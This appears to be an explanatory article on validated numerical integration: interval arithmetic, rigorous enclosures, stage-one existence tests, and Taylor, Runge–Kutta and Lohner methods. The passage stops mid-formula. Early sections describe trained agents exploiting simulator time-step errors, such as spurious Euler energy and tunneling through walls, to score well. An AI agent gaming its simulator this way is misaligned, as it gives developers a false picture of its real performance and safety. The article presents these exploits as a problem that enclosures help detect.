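# Validated numerical integration: rigorous enclosures of continuous-time trajectories and their use against simulator exploits

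## What is the difference between approximating a trajectory and enclosing it?

Validated numerical integration computes rigorous bounds on the solutions of differential equations. An ordinary simulator returns a sequence of points that should lie near the true trajectory, whereas a validated integrator returns a sequence of sets and a proof that the true trajectory passes through them. Mathematicians have used such sets to prove theorems about chaotic systems, and control engineers use them to check that a controller never steers a system into a dangerous state. They may also matter for AI safety, because developers often train an agent, or verify its behaviour, against a model of its environment (a world model), and the agent can succeed there by exploiting numerical errors that the real environment does not share.

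### Time steps and their errors

In the differential equation x' = f(x), x is the state of a system, such as a list of positions and velocities, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. The equation together with a starting state, or a set of starting states, forms an initial value problem. The flow of the equation is the map that takes each starting state to the state at time t.

Most equations of practical interest have no known formula for their flow, so programs advance in steps of length h. The simplest rule is the explicit Euler method, x_{n+1} = x_n + h f(x_n), which follows the tangent of the trajectory for a time h and then computes a new tangent.

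An approximate trajectory differs from the true one because of truncation error and rounding error. Truncation error comes from replacing continuous time with finite steps. A single Euler step of size h misses the solution by roughly (h²/2)x''. The number of steps needed to cover a fixed time grows in proportion to 1/h, so the total error shrinks only in proportion to h, as Rosen derives in *The Failure of Naive Integration*. Rounding error arises because the computer keeps about sixteen significant digits and rounds after each operation. In a typical simulator, truncation error is far larger, and it would remain even on a machine with unlimited precision.

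An oscillator shows how much damage truncation can do. Take x' = v, v' = -x, a mass on a spring with all constants set to 1. Its energy is (x² + v²)/2 and never changes. One Euler step gives x + hv and v - hx, and the new sum of squares is

(x + hv)² + (v - hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + v²).

Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, a hundred steps cover a little more than one and a half oscillations and multiply the energy by 1.01^100, about 2.70, although the true energy stays constant. Halving the step and taking two hundred still multiplies it by 1.65. The true state circles the origin in the plane of x and v, but each Euler step moves along a tangent and so lands outside the circle. A Durham University lecture, *Harmonic motion*, makes the same calculation for a pendulum and concludes that the method must fail at any step size.

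The second example has no truncation error in the computed positions. A ball flies at 100 m/s towards a wall 0.1 m thick, and the simulator tests for contact once per 0.01 s step, so the ball moves 1 m between tests. If the ball is at 5 m on one test and 6 m on the next, and the wall stands between 5.4 m and 5.5 m, the simulator detects no contact and the ball continues on the far side. For a very small ball and a wall placed at random, the simulator would miss nine collisions in ten.

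Physics engine programmers call this tunneling. Catto (2013), in *Continuous Collision*, describes the usual remedy of making the floor thicker, which fails when objects move fast enough. His own method is more careful but still misses some collisions. He accepts this because his main aim is to keep objects from falling out of the game world, which is sensible for a game. The problem also arises in more serious settings. *Efficient n-to-n Collision Detection for Space Debris using 4D AABB Trees* (2019) defines collisions in continuous time but, for convenience, works with multiples of a fixed time step, and warns that the step should be kept small.

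### Discretization exploits

A discretization exploit is behaviour that scores well or looks safe only because the simulator advances in finite time steps. For example, an agent might gain energy from the errors of Euler's method, or pass through a wall by moving fast enough. The advantage disappears under the exact solution of the same equations. Profiting from a wrong friction coefficient is not a discretization exploit, because the exact solution would reward it too.

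The oscillator explains much of why an optimizer finds such errors when ordinary testing does not. By Rosen's derivation, each Euler step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω² at frequency ω. With h = 0.01 and ω = 1, one simulated second adds about 1% to the energy, which a tester who tries slow, ordinary motions will hardly notice. At ω = 20, the same second multiplies the energy by about 50. An optimizer rewarded for speed can improve steadily by raising the frequency, because each increase adds more spurious energy, and it ends up in a region that the tester had no reason to sample. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) includes an early case, Karl Sims's evolved swimming creatures of the 1990s, which twitched small body parts.

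Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, put the point in general form. The usual measure of a simulator is its average error over some collection of states. What matters for an agent in training is the largest gap, over all policies π that the agent might adopt, between the value of π in reality and its value in the simulator:

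max over π of |V_π(M) - V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real environment and M̂ the simulator. A model can be right on 99% of transitions and still fail on one that a policy learns to visit again and again. They also prove that the search for the worst policy is itself equivalent to a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's one-step error as the reward. No special cunning is needed to find the weak spot, then; the ordinary training machinery will do.

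*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives a measured example, although the simulator errors came from gaps in the training data rather than time steps. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on held-out recordings. At most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes outside the learned simulator.

### Why an error estimate is not a bound

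A better integrator can reduce the error, and for the oscillator this works rather well. In the textbook chapter *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, explicit Euler spirals outward on a planetary orbit even at a step size of h = 0.0005. The symplectic Euler method, a variant that respects the geometry of mechanical systems, keeps the energy error bounded at a step a hundred times as large. But the computed ellipse is distorted and slowly rotates, unlike the true one, and the output doesn't indicate how large the error is.

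Adaptive solvers do produce such a statement, but only as an estimate. The Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method (RKF45) computes each step with two formulas, one of fourth and one of fifth order, and takes the difference as an estimate of the error. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, the solver shortens the step. Both formulas use values of f from the same few points, so the estimate can miss what happens between them. Suppose the wall from the earlier example is a strong repelling force that acts between 0.6 m and 0.7 m into a one-metre step. RKF45 evaluates the force at the fractions 0, 1/4, 3/8, 1/2, 12/13 and 1 of the step, and it is zero at all of them. The two formulas therefore agree, the estimated error is zero apart from rounding, and the solver lengthens the next step.

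A second gap exists even for smooth equations, because the tolerance controls only the error of a single step, and small errors accumulate or grow afterwards. A Harvey Mudd College course page, *Differential Equations*, plots the energy error of RKF45 on the plain oscillator under the heading "Failure of energy conservation".

An exact expression for the truncation error does exist. For one variable and one Euler step it is

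x(t + h) = x(t) + h f(x(t)) + (h²/2) x''(ξ),

where ξ is some moment between t and t + h. Nobody knows which moment. Alexandre dit Sandretto (2020), in *Validated simulation of ODEs*, gives the corresponding formula for the whole Runge–Kutta family, and it contains the same unknown ξ. An estimate fills in a convenient value. A bound has to hold for every state that the solution might pass through during the step, so it needs a range for the solution before it can say anything about the error.

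### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic supplies the ranges. It computes with pairs [a, b] in place of single numbers:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d, b - c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

The program rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. With three decimals, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334]. Rounding both ends to the nearest value would give [0.333, 0.333], which does not contain 1/3. Outward rounding preserves the inclusion property, meaning that if F is the interval version of a function f, then F(X) contains f(x) for every x in X. Zhang and Yap (2025), in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem*, also require that F(X) converge to f(p) as X shrinks to the point p. Without this condition, an interval version that always returned an enormous range would qualify.

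The American mathematician Ramon Moore had the idea of using intervals for automatic error analysis in 1958 and set it out in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. He was also among the pioneers of validated methods for initial value problems, which appeared almost from the start of the field.

Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of an expression. For x in [0, 1], it evaluates x - x as [0, 1] - [0, 1] = [-1, 1], although the answer is 0, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated quantities. This is called the dependency problem. Rewriting the expression can help. Over [0, 1], x(1 - x) evaluates to [0, 1], while the equivalent 1/4 - (x - 1/2)² gives the exact range, [0, 1/4]. Cutting the interval into pieces also helps. With ten equal pieces, x - x evaluates to [-0.1, 0.1], but cutting each of six variables into ten pieces produces a million boxes.

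Dependency is especially harmful when a computation feeds its result back into itself, as an integrator does. For example, the solutions of x' = -x all decay to zero, but Euler's method with h = 0.1, applied to an interval X, computes X - 0.1·X at each step and widens the interval by a factor of 1.1. After a hundred steps the interval is nearly 14,000 times its original width, whereas the true set of states has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000. Writing the step as 0.9·X removes the problem in this case, but larger systems seldom allow such a simple fix.

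### Enclosures

Interval arithmetic alone does not enclose a trajectory, because it bounds rounding error but not truncation error. Running the Euler computation for the oscillator in interval arithmetic from a single starting point gives a very narrow range around 2.70 for the energy factor, and the true value of 1 lies well outside it. A validated method is therefore an ordinary scheme "extended with interval analysis tools to bound the local truncation error", in the words of *Sensitivity-based Heuristic for Guaranteed Global Optimization with Nonlinear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019).

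A single step of x' = x from x(0) = 1 with h = 0.1 shows the difference. Euler's method gives 1.1. Suppose the solver has already proved, by a method explained in the next section, that the solution stays within [1, 1.2] during the whole step. Since x'' = x, x''(ξ) also lies in [1, 1.2], and the truncation error lies in 0.005 · [1, 1.2] = [0.005, 0.006]. Adding this interval to Euler's result shows that the solution at the end of the step must lie in [1.105, 1.106]. Its true value is e^0.1, about 1.10517.

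Both sets in this calculation are enclosures, computed sets that provably contain the true solution. An end enclosure, here [1.105, 1.106], contains the state at the end of the step. A full enclosure, here [1, 1.2], contains every state the solution passes through during the step. For a set B of starting states, an end enclosure contains x(h) for every solution x that starts in B, and a full enclosure contains x(t) for every such solution and all t from 0 to h.

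The distinction is essential for safety because only a full enclosure of the ball's flight has to overlap the wall. The end enclosures would lie on either side of it, so anyone who checked only those would miss the collision, as the simulator did.

Enclosing a solution also means proving that it exists. The solution of x' = x² from x(0) = 1 is 1/(1 - t), which goes to infinity at t = 1, but four Euler steps of 0.25 give a finite value there, 3.65. Nedialkov, Jackson and Corliss, in *Validated solutions of initial value problems for ordinary differential equations*, list this proof of existence as one of two advantages of validated methods: if the method returns a result, the problem has a unique solution, and the result contains it.

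### Soundness and conservatism

A verification method is sound if its "safe" verdict is never wrong about the mathematical model it was given. Conservatism is how much larger an enclosure is than the true set of states. Suppose that values above 1.15 are dangerous in the example x' = x. The full enclosure [1, 1.2] extends past this limit, so the check raises an alarm. The alarm is false because the solution never exceeds 1.106 during the step, but the method is still sound. A second pass with the truncation term narrows the full enclosure to [1, 1.106] and clears the alarm.

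Collision detection gives unusually clear figures on this trade-off. In *A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection*, Wang, Ferguson and colleagues (2020) tested algorithms that look for contact at every moment between two frames. Three of the algorithms performed as follows on about 59 million queries taken from simulations.

| Algorithm | Missed collisions | False alarms |
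|---|---:|---:|
| Popular floating-point root finder | 7,501 | 0 |
| TightCCD, with conservative error margins | 0 | 177,915 |
| Interval-style bisection by Wang and colleagues | 0 | 19 |

The third algorithm took about three times as long as TightCCD. This is encouraging, but it is an easy case for enclosures because each query has only three unknowns and the motion between frames is a straight line known in advance. The guarantee covers only that line, so if the object really follows a curve, a sound answer about the line can miss a real collision.

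Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the set of all conceivable states encloses every trajectory. In *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP*, Zhang and Yap (2026) therefore also require that the cover of the end states exceed the true set by at most a chosen ε in each coordinate, and that the algorithm provably halt whenever the solutions exist. They note that most validated solvers are only "partially correct", meaning that the answer is right if the program stops, but nobody has proved that it will.

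## How does a solver prove that one time step contains the true solution?

In the example x' = x above, the bound on the truncation error relied on the solution staying within [1, 1.2] during the step. Most validated solvers prove a bound like this on the solution at the start of every step. In stage one, the solver finds a rough full enclosure, called an a priori enclosure in the literature, and a step size h for which it holds. In stage two, it uses that enclosure to bound the truncation error, which gives a much tighter end enclosure from which the next step starts. Fazal and Neumaier, in *Error bounds for initial value problems by optimization*, list seven packages that work this way, including AWA, VNODE-LP and COSY INFINITY, and describe them all as refinements of Moore's original method. Zhang and Yap call such programs A/B-algorithms because a run alternates the two stages, ABAB…AB.

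### Trapping the solution in a box

Let x0 be the starting state and B a trial box around it. The solver computes an interval f(B) that contains the value of f at every point of B, and checks whether

x0 + [0, h]·f(B) ⊆ B.

If the containment holds, the equation has exactly one solution from x0 up to time h, and that solution stays in B throughout. The same check covers every starting state in a set X0 if X0 replaces x0. *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's* (Nedialkov and Jackson, 2001) gives the test in this form.

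Because f(B) contains every velocity the state can have inside B, the left-hand side contains every point the state could reach within time h at those velocities. All of these points lie in B, so the state cannot leave B before the step ends.

This argument assumes that there is a solution to follow, and the proof has to establish that too. It uses the Picard operator, which turns a curve y into a new curve P(y):

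P(y)(t) = x0 + ∫₀ᵗ f(y(s)) ds.

A curve solves the initial value problem exactly when P leaves it unchanged. For x' = x² and x(0) = 1, applying P to the constant curve y = 1 gives 1 + t, and applying it again gives 1 + t + t² + t³/3. At t = 0.1, the first three applications give 1.1, 1.1103 and 1.1111. The true solution, 1/(1 - t), is also 1.1111 to four decimals.

If a continuous curve y stays in B from time 0 to h, then every value f(y(s)) lies in f(B). The integral up to time t therefore lies in t·f(B), and P(y)(t) lies in x0 + [0, h]·f(B). By the test, this set is inside B, so P maps the set of all such curves into itself. Banach's fixed-point theorem says that a map of a complete space into itself has exactly one fixed point if it shrinks all distances by some constant factor below 1.

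The solver doesn't need to check separately that P shrinks the gap between two curves, because this follows if f has a Lipschitz constant L on B, meaning that f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than L times the distance between x and y. A continuously differentiable f always has such a constant on a bounded box. P then at least halves the gap, provided the gap is measured with the weight e^(-2Lt), which makes later differences count for less.

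Without the Lipschitz condition, the test can give a wrong answer. Take x' = √|x| with x(0) = 0, and let B contain only the point 0. Then f(B) = 0 and the test passes for any h. The constant solution x = 0 stays in B, but x = t²/4 solves the same problem and leaves B immediately. A validated solver therefore needs a guarantee that f is smooth on an open region around B. For higher-order formulas, bounding a remainder of order k requires f to have k - 1 continuous derivatives there. A contact force that switches on abruptly breaks these conditions if B overlaps the switching point.

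The containment is also easy to audit, because nobody needs to trust how the solver found B. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) builds on this by requiring a proof checker to confirm a Picard containment with a small positive margin. The paper's enclosures are polynomials with error bands rather than boxes.

### A step of x' = x², worked in full

Start from x(0) = 1 with h = 0.1 and try B = [1, 1.3]. Squaring gives f(B) = [1, 1.69], so

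1 + [0, 0.1]·[1, 1.69] = [1, 1.169].

P maps every curve in B = [1, 1.3] to a curve in the smaller box [1, 1.169]. This proves that the solution exists up to t = 0.1 and stays in that smaller box.

The trial box must be somewhat larger than the exact range of the solution during the step. That range is [1, 1.1112], rounded outward, and it fails the test because it maps to [1, 1.1235]. A box [1, b] passes only if 1 + 0.1b² ≤ b, which holds for b between about 1.127 and 8.873, so even a poor guess such as [1, 8] passes. Feeding the result back into the formula lowers its upper end from 1.169 to 1.137 and then to 1.130, but never below 1.127. This limit is above the solution's true maximum because the formula lets the state move at the highest speed in the box for the whole step, while the true solution reaches its highest speed only at the end.

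Stage two removes most of this excess. Since x'' = 2x·x' = 2x³, the first-order expansion is

x(0.1) = 1 + 0.1·1 + (0.01/2)·2x(ξ)³ = 1.1 + 0.01·x(ξ)³

for some moment ξ during the step. Stage one has shown that x(ξ) lies in [1, 1.169], whatever ξ is. The cube therefore lies in [1, 1.598] and the end enclosure is [1.1100, 1.1160]. One more derivative, x''' = 6x⁴, gives the second-order version:

x(0.1) = 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001·x(ξ)⁴, which lies in [1.1110, 1.1119].

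The truth is 1.1111…, inside both intervals. Euler's value of 1.1 lies outside both.

The second enclosure is about seven times narrower than the first, though both use the same rough box. Each additional order multiplies the remainder by roughly 0.1 · 1.169, and with a tenth-order remainder the enclosure is 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ wide. A rough box in stage one therefore adds little width to the enclosure as long as the order is high enough.

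A safety check must also cover the states during the step. The solver can enclose them by evaluating the same expansion over the whole interval [0, h] instead of at h, as Zhang and Yap do to refine their full enclosures. In this example, the first-order version narrows the full enclosure from [1, 1.169] to [1, 1.116].

When the state has several components, the unknown moment ξ can differ between them. This does not weaken the bound, because B contains the state at all of these moments. When the step starts from a set of states, plain interval evaluation of the polynomial part widens the result, and the extra width can grow over many steps.

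### Taylor coefficients from automatic differentiation

Deriving x'' = 2x³ by hand is easy, but the formula for the twentieth derivative of a robot's equations of motion would fill pages. Solvers compute derivative values by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to numerical coefficients as the program runs, without writing out a formula.

Write the solution as x(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t² + …, where cᵢ is the i-th derivative divided by i!. The coefficients of a product come from multiplying two series, so the i-th coefficient of x² is

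uᵢ = c₀cᵢ + c₁cᵢ₋₁ + … + cᵢc₀.

The equation x' = x² then requires (i + 1)·cᵢ₊₁ = uᵢ. From c₀ = 1 the program gets c₁ = 1, then u₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1, then u₂ = 3 and c₃ = 1, and so on. Division, exponentials and trigonometric functions have similar recurrences. Unlike finite differences, the recurrences add no truncation error of their own, and interval arithmetic bounds the rounding error.

The solver runs this recurrence twice in each step. The first run starts from the state and produces the polynomial. The second starts from the rough box and produces the remainder. With c₀ = [1, 1.169], the second run gives c₂ = [1, 1.598] and c₃ = [1, 1.868], the ranges used in the worked step. For each multiplication in f, the work grows roughly with the square of the order. VNODE, VSPODE and ADIODES take this part from the FADBAD and TADIFF family of packages, according to Fazal and Neumaier.

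### Choosing the step size and the order

Both stages limit the step size, because stage one has to find a box that passes and stage two has to keep the remainder within a tolerance. Nedialkov, Jackson and Pryce (2001), in *An Effective High-Order Interval Method for Validating Existence and Uniqueness*, describe taking large steps in stage one as a major difficulty. The simple test is restrictive. For x' = x² from x = 1, a box [1, b] passes only if 1 + hb² ≤ b, which is possible only for h ≤ 1/4, although the true solution exists until t = 1.

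Their remedy is to put more of the Taylor series into the test:

c₀ + c₁t + … + cₖ₋₁tᵏ⁻¹ + tᵏ·cₖ(B) ⊆ B for all t from 0 to h,

where cₖ(B) is the range of the k-th coefficient over B. With k = 10, the box [1, 2] passes at h = 0.4, since the polynomial reaches about 1.667 and the remainder adds at most 0.215. Nedialkov and Jackson report that for many problems this version is more efficient overall, even though each attempt costs more.

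Even the high-order test has an upper limit on step size, which is h = 1/2 for this equation. The Taylor series converges only within the distance to the solution's nearest singularity, which may be at a complex value of time. For example, 1/(1 + t²) is smooth for all real t, but its series around 0 converges only for |t| < 1 because of the singularities at ±i. *Certifying trajectories of dynamical systems* (van der Hoeven, 2025) uses this distance as the main guide to step size at high precision.

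Van der Hoeven also gets longer steps from a finer error bound. Suppose the solver tries to enclose the solution of x' = λx in a polynomial plus an error band of constant width ε. Integrating the band over the step gives an error of up to λhε, which fits back into the band only if h < 1/λ. If the band has the form ε·tⁿ, it integrates to λε·tⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), so the step only has to satisfy h < (n + 1)/λ. This requires a separate error bound for every coefficient of the polynomial, but he expects the extra work to be negligible at high precision.

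Many solvers keep the order fixed and adapt the step size h. DynIbex, a C++ tool for validated Runge–Kutta integration, does this by comparing the truncation bound with a tolerance, using a rule given in *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods* (Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, 2016). After a successful step, the solver multiplies h by 0.9·(1/r)^(1/p), where r is the ratio of the bound to the tolerance and p is the order. It keeps this factor between 0.4 and 1.8. If r exceeds 1, the solver halves h and starts again from stage one.

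### When stage one fails

If the test fails, the solution may still exist throughout the step. For x' = x² from x = 1, no box passes the simple test at h = 0.3, although the solution is still well behaved at that time. The solver can try a larger box or a shorter step. For a smooth f and a finite starting state, a short enough step always works. If B extends at least a distance d beyond the start in every direction, and no component of f exceeds M in absolute value on B, the test passes for h ≤ d/M. Partial differential equations are harder because the state becomes an infinite list of coefficients that may change at arbitrarily fast rates. *Rigorous C₁ integration of dissipative PDEs* (2026) extends a similar test to such lists and proves that, for a certain class of sets, it passes when the step is small enough.

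The usual trouble is therefore slow progress, and near a finite-time blow-up the permitted steps shrink toward zero. For x' = x², the solution starting from a state x blows up after a time 1/x, and the simple test allows a step of at most 1/(4x), so each step covers at most a quarter of the remaining time. Starting from x = 1, twenty steps of the greatest permitted length reach only t = 0.997, and no number of steps reaches the blow-up at t = 1. Euler's method reached t = 1 in four steps of 0.25 without any warning, but stage one fails on the second of those steps.

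Programs behave differently at this point. The published pseudocode for DynIbex never lowers h below a set minimum. If stage one fails at that minimum, the program tries the same step again, so near a blow-up it would repeat the step forever. *Improving the Round Taylor Method and an automatic procedure to solve ODEs* (Perdomo, 2026) gives a procedure that reports the step at which certification stops. The procedure handles polynomial equations in exact rational arithmetic, without an interval library, and in one example it certifies an error below 10⁻²⁰.

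Stiff equations cause a different kind of failure. They combine components that die out quickly with others that change slowly, as in a chemical reaction with short-lived intermediates. For a fast component x' = -1000x, the simple test passes only if h ≤ 0.001 from any nonzero starting value, however small. Covering an hour of simulated time then takes at least 3.6 million steps, even if nothing visible happens after the first hundredth of a second.

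### Hermite–Obreschkoff formulas and VNODE

Ordinary solvers handle stiffness with implicit formulas, in which the unknown end state appears on both sides of the equation. VNODE and its successor VNODE-LP use an interval version of one family of these formulas for stage two.

A Taylor method expands the solution around the start of the step only. A Hermite–Obreschkoff formula also expands it around the end and matches the two expansions. The simplest case uses one derivative on each side and is the familiar trapezoidal rule, with its error term:

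x(h) - (h/2)·f(x(h)) = x(0) + (h/2)·f(x(0)) - (h³/12)·x'''(ξ).

For x' = x² with h = 0.1, the rough box from stage one bounds the error term 0.0005·x(ξ)⁴ within [0.0005, 0.00094], so the end state y satisfies y - 0.05y² ∈ [1.0490, 1.0495]. Solving this quadratic inside the rough box gives an end enclosure of about [1.1107, 1.1113]. This is a little over half as wide as the second-order Taylor enclosure, and both use the same third derivative.

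The advantage grows quickly with the order. With p derivatives at the start and q at the end, the remainder is p!·q!/(p + q)! times that of a Taylor method of the same order. For p = q = 8, this factor is 1/12,870. Larger systems can't be solved with the quadratic formula, so the method first computes a preliminary end enclosure, the predictor, and then tightens it with a Newton-like step, the corrector. This adds one matrix inversion and a few matrix multiplications per step. *An Interval Hermite-Obreschkoff Method for Computing Rigorous Bounds on the Solution* presents the scheme as an alternative to interval Taylor series, until then the only effective approach, and states that it needs fewer Taylor coefficients.

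But it does not remove the step-size limit on stiff problems. Nedialkov and Jackson analysed both methods on x' = -λx with a constant step, and found that the remainder term limits the step even where the underlying formula does not. By their criterion, the width of the enclosure grows without limit once hλ exceeds 2.88 for the interval version of the trapezoidal rule, or 1.37 for that of the second-order Taylor method. The ordinary trapezoidal rule is stable at any step size. They conclude that a validated method for stiff problems needs a stable formula for the truncation error as well as a stable underlying formula, which an interval version of a good stiff solver doesn't automatically have.

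### Runge–Kutta methods and DynIbex

Runge–Kutta methods evaluate f at several points per step and combine the results. Heun's method, for example, computes k₁ = f(x0) and k₂ = f(x0 + h·k₁) and returns x0 + h(k₁ + k₂)/2. Most ordinary simulation uses these methods, but their truncation error is much harder to write down than a Taylor remainder.

Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot obtain it from the theory that John Butcher developed in the 1960s. A method has order p if the Taylor series of its result, as a function of h, agrees with that of the exact solution through the term in hᵖ. The error then comes from the difference between the two remainders of order p + 1. Butcher's theory writes both as sums of products of derivatives of f, with one product for each rooted tree of p + 1 nodes. For Heun's method and one variable, the resulting formula is

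(h³/6)·(f'·f'·f - ½·f''·f·f), evaluated at x(ξ).

DynIbex evaluates such an error formula over the rough box. For Heun's method applied to x' = x², the formula reduces to h³x⁴/2. Adding its range over the box to Heun's result of 1.1105 gives the end enclosure [1.1110, 1.1115].

The published derivation has a gap, however. It uses Butcher's expression for the derivatives of the numerical result, which holds at h = 0, as though it also held at intermediate step lengths. For x' = 1/x with x(0) = 1, the two products in Heun's error formula cancel exactly, so the formula gives an error of zero. But Heun's method returns 1.095455 at h = 0.1, and the true value is 1.095445. Plain interval arithmetic does not cancel the products and returns an error bound of about ±0.00006, which happens to cover the difference. A sharper evaluation would shrink the bound towards zero and exclude the true solution.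 A sound version would have to bound the derivatives of the numerical formula separately, over all step lengths from 0 to h.

Evaluating the error directly is practical only for small systems. There are already 1,842 different trees with eleven nodes, and the evaluation takes on the order of nᵖ⁺¹ operations for n variables and a method of order p. In his later lecture, Alexandre dit Sandretto gives a factorized form based on automatic differentiation that needs about n(p + 1)^(5/2) operations. For ten variables and order four, this lowers the count from about 100,000 to about 560.

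For implicit Runge–Kutta methods, the slopes k₁, k₂, … appear on both sides of their own equations. DynIbex starts each slope at the interval f(B), uses its equation to compute a new interval, and keeps the overlap of the two. It repeats this until the intervals stop shrinking. The same formulas can also be used in stage one, where earlier solvers used only explicit ones. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot hope that this will help with stiff problems, and their solver integrated a stiff oil-reservoir model to t = 50, but they say that more work is needed to establish the benefit.

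DynIbex also replaces most of its interval arithmetic with affine arithmetic, which tracks the source of each uncertainty. It writes a quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, each ranging over [-1, 1]. A number x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε. An Euler step of x' = -x with h = 0.5 is x - 0.5x, which equals 0.25 + 0.25ε, or exactly [0, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic gives [-0.5, 1] for the same expression. Quantities that share noise symbols together describe a zonotope, a centrally symmetric polytope, and rotating a zonotope adds no excess.

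Each multiplication of two uncertain quantities adds a new noise symbol, so the lists of terms grow, and DynIbex periodically merges the small terms. The overlap of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, so the solver first narrows the implicit slopes in interval arithmetic, then evaluates their equations once more in affine arithmetic.

Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot compared their fourth-order methods with other solvers on VERICOMP, a public collection of test problems. After one simulated second, a Runge–Kutta method had the narrowest enclosure in 103 cases and VNODE-LP in 70. In the longer runs of up to ten seconds, the counts were 58 and 44. They caution that the comparison favours them because they entered several methods.

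## Why do enclosures grow, and how do Lohner's method and CAPD limit the growth?

The end enclosure of each step is the starting set of the next, so any excess carries into all later steps. Enclosures grow for two reasons. The first is that nearby trajectories move apart in some systems, and any correct enclosure must widen with them. The second is the wrapping effect. At each step the solver fits a simple shape, such as an axis-aligned box, around a rotated or bent set, which adds states that no trajectory reaches. Storing the set in a better form can remove much of the wrapping, but it cannot reduce the true divergence.

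An example in *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) shows growth from both divergence and wrapping. Near an unstable equilibrium, one step of 0.46 time units doubles distances in one direction and halves them in another. In the long run, the true set therefore doubles in length with each step, but an upright box refitted at every step becomes ten times as wide each time. Divergence accounts for a factor of two, and wrapping for the remaining factor of five.

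### Wrapping on the oscillator

The flow of the oscillator x' = v, v' = -x only rotates the plane, so trajectories do not diverge, but their enclosures still grow through wrapping. After a time h, the state (x, v) has moved to (x cos h + v sin h, -x sin h + v cos h). An upright square of width w is therefore rotated through an angle h, and the smallest upright box around it has width (cos h + sin h)·w, which is 1.095w for h = 0.1. The next step rotates this whole box, including corners that no trajectory from the original square reaches, and encloses it in a still larger one.

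A revolution takes 2π/h steps, so the width grows by a factor of (cos h + sin h)^(2π/h). For small h, cos h + sin h is close to e^h, so this factor approaches e^(2π), about 535.

Shorter steps make this worse. Four steps of a quarter turn cause no growth, because each maps the square onto itself. Eight steps of an eighth of a turn multiply the width by 16, steps of 0.1 by 297, and steps of 0.01 by 503. Cutting the starting set into small boxes doesn't help, since each piece grows by the same factor. Starting from a single point doesn't prevent the growth either, because rounding gives the first end enclosure a width of around 10⁻¹⁶. Growing by a factor of 535 per revolution, this width reaches 1 in about six revolutions.

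Wrapping can also make an enclosure grow exponentially when the true states converge. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives the example of a digital filter that computes each value from the last two as 1.8xₙ₋₁ - 0.9xₙ₋₂ plus a bounded input. Its output settles near 14. In interval arithmetic, the output is 117 wide after ten iterations and 10³³ wide after a hundred. Multiplying an interval by -0.9 gives the same width as multiplying it by 0.9, so the widths follow the same recurrence with all signs positive. In the long run, the original recurrence multiplies differences by 0.949 per iteration, while the one with positive signs multiplies them by 2.208.

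### Lohner's method

Rudolf Lohner's remedy, which he set out in his 1988 thesis and built into the program AWA, is to let the coordinate frame turn with the set. Let T be the Taylor polynomial map for one step, X the current set and c its centre. The solver first computes an interval matrix S that contains the partial derivatives of T at every point of X. By the mean value theorem,

T(x) ∈ T(c) + S·(x - c) for every x in X.

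This is the mean value form. It splits the step into the motion of one point, which the solver can compute very accurately, and a matrix S that acts on deviations from that point. If the solver multiplies S by an upright box of deviations, the result is again an upright box, so the wrapping returns. Nedialkov and Jackson report that this direct approach often works poorly.

Lohner therefore stores the set as a centre plus a matrix times a box, c + A·R. After the step, the deviations are S·A·R plus the truncation error z from stage one, with its midpoint moved into the new centre. The solver chooses a new matrix A' and computes the new box as

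R' = (A'⁻¹·S·A)·R + A'⁻¹·z.

The solver must multiply the three matrices first and then apply the product to the box, so that it never forms an intermediate upright box in the original coordinates.

The parallelepiped method sets A' to the midpoint of S·A, so that the matrix in brackets is close to the identity and R hardly changes. This works well on rotations but fails near Neumaier's unstable equilibrium, where both columns of A' turn towards the direction that doubles and A' becomes nearly singular. After 25 steps, A' stretches its most stretched direction roughly 4²⁵, or 10¹⁵, times more than its least stretched one, and multiplying z by the inverse of A' magnifies the error enormously.

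Lohner's better choice uses QR factorization, which writes a matrix as a product Q·R̂. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R̂ has only zeros below its diagonal. The solver factorizes the midpoint of S·A, takes Q as the new frame and discards R̂. This frame can never become nearly singular, and its inverse is its transpose. However, the box no longer fits a slanted set exactly. Lohner recommends reordering the columns before the factorization so that the frame follows the longest edge of the set.

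On the oscillator, S·A is a rotation, Q is the same rotation and R̂ is the identity. The frame turns with the set, so the box keeps its width. Only the local errors widen the enclosure, and they add instead of multiplying. With h = 0.1 and an error of 10⁻¹⁵ per step, the width grows by less than 10⁻¹³ per revolution and stays below 10⁻¹⁰ after a thousand revolutions.

Nedialkov and Jackson analysed the method on linear systems with constant coefficients. If the eigenvalues of the step matrix have distinct magnitudes, the growth rate of the error bound approaches that of an ordinary Taylor method. For Neumaier's equilibrium, this reduces the growth from a factor of ten per step to a factor of two. They have a weaker result for complex pairs of eigenvalues, supported by examples in which the bound is usually not much larger than the ordinary method's error.

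Using one fixed frame for all steps would take less computation. For n steps and d variables, Revol estimates about d³ + nd² operations, against nd³ for Lohner's method. But the error bound for a fixed frame contains the n-th power of a number that measures how far the eigenvectors are from perpendicular, while Lohner's bound contains that number only once. Zhang and Yap say that experts regard his method as the best remedy for wrapping, but that nobody has studied the complexity and numerical behaviour of its repeated transformations.

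A further refinement separates the uncertainty in the starting state from the errors that the solver adds along the way. The set then takes the form

c + C·R₀ + Q·R,

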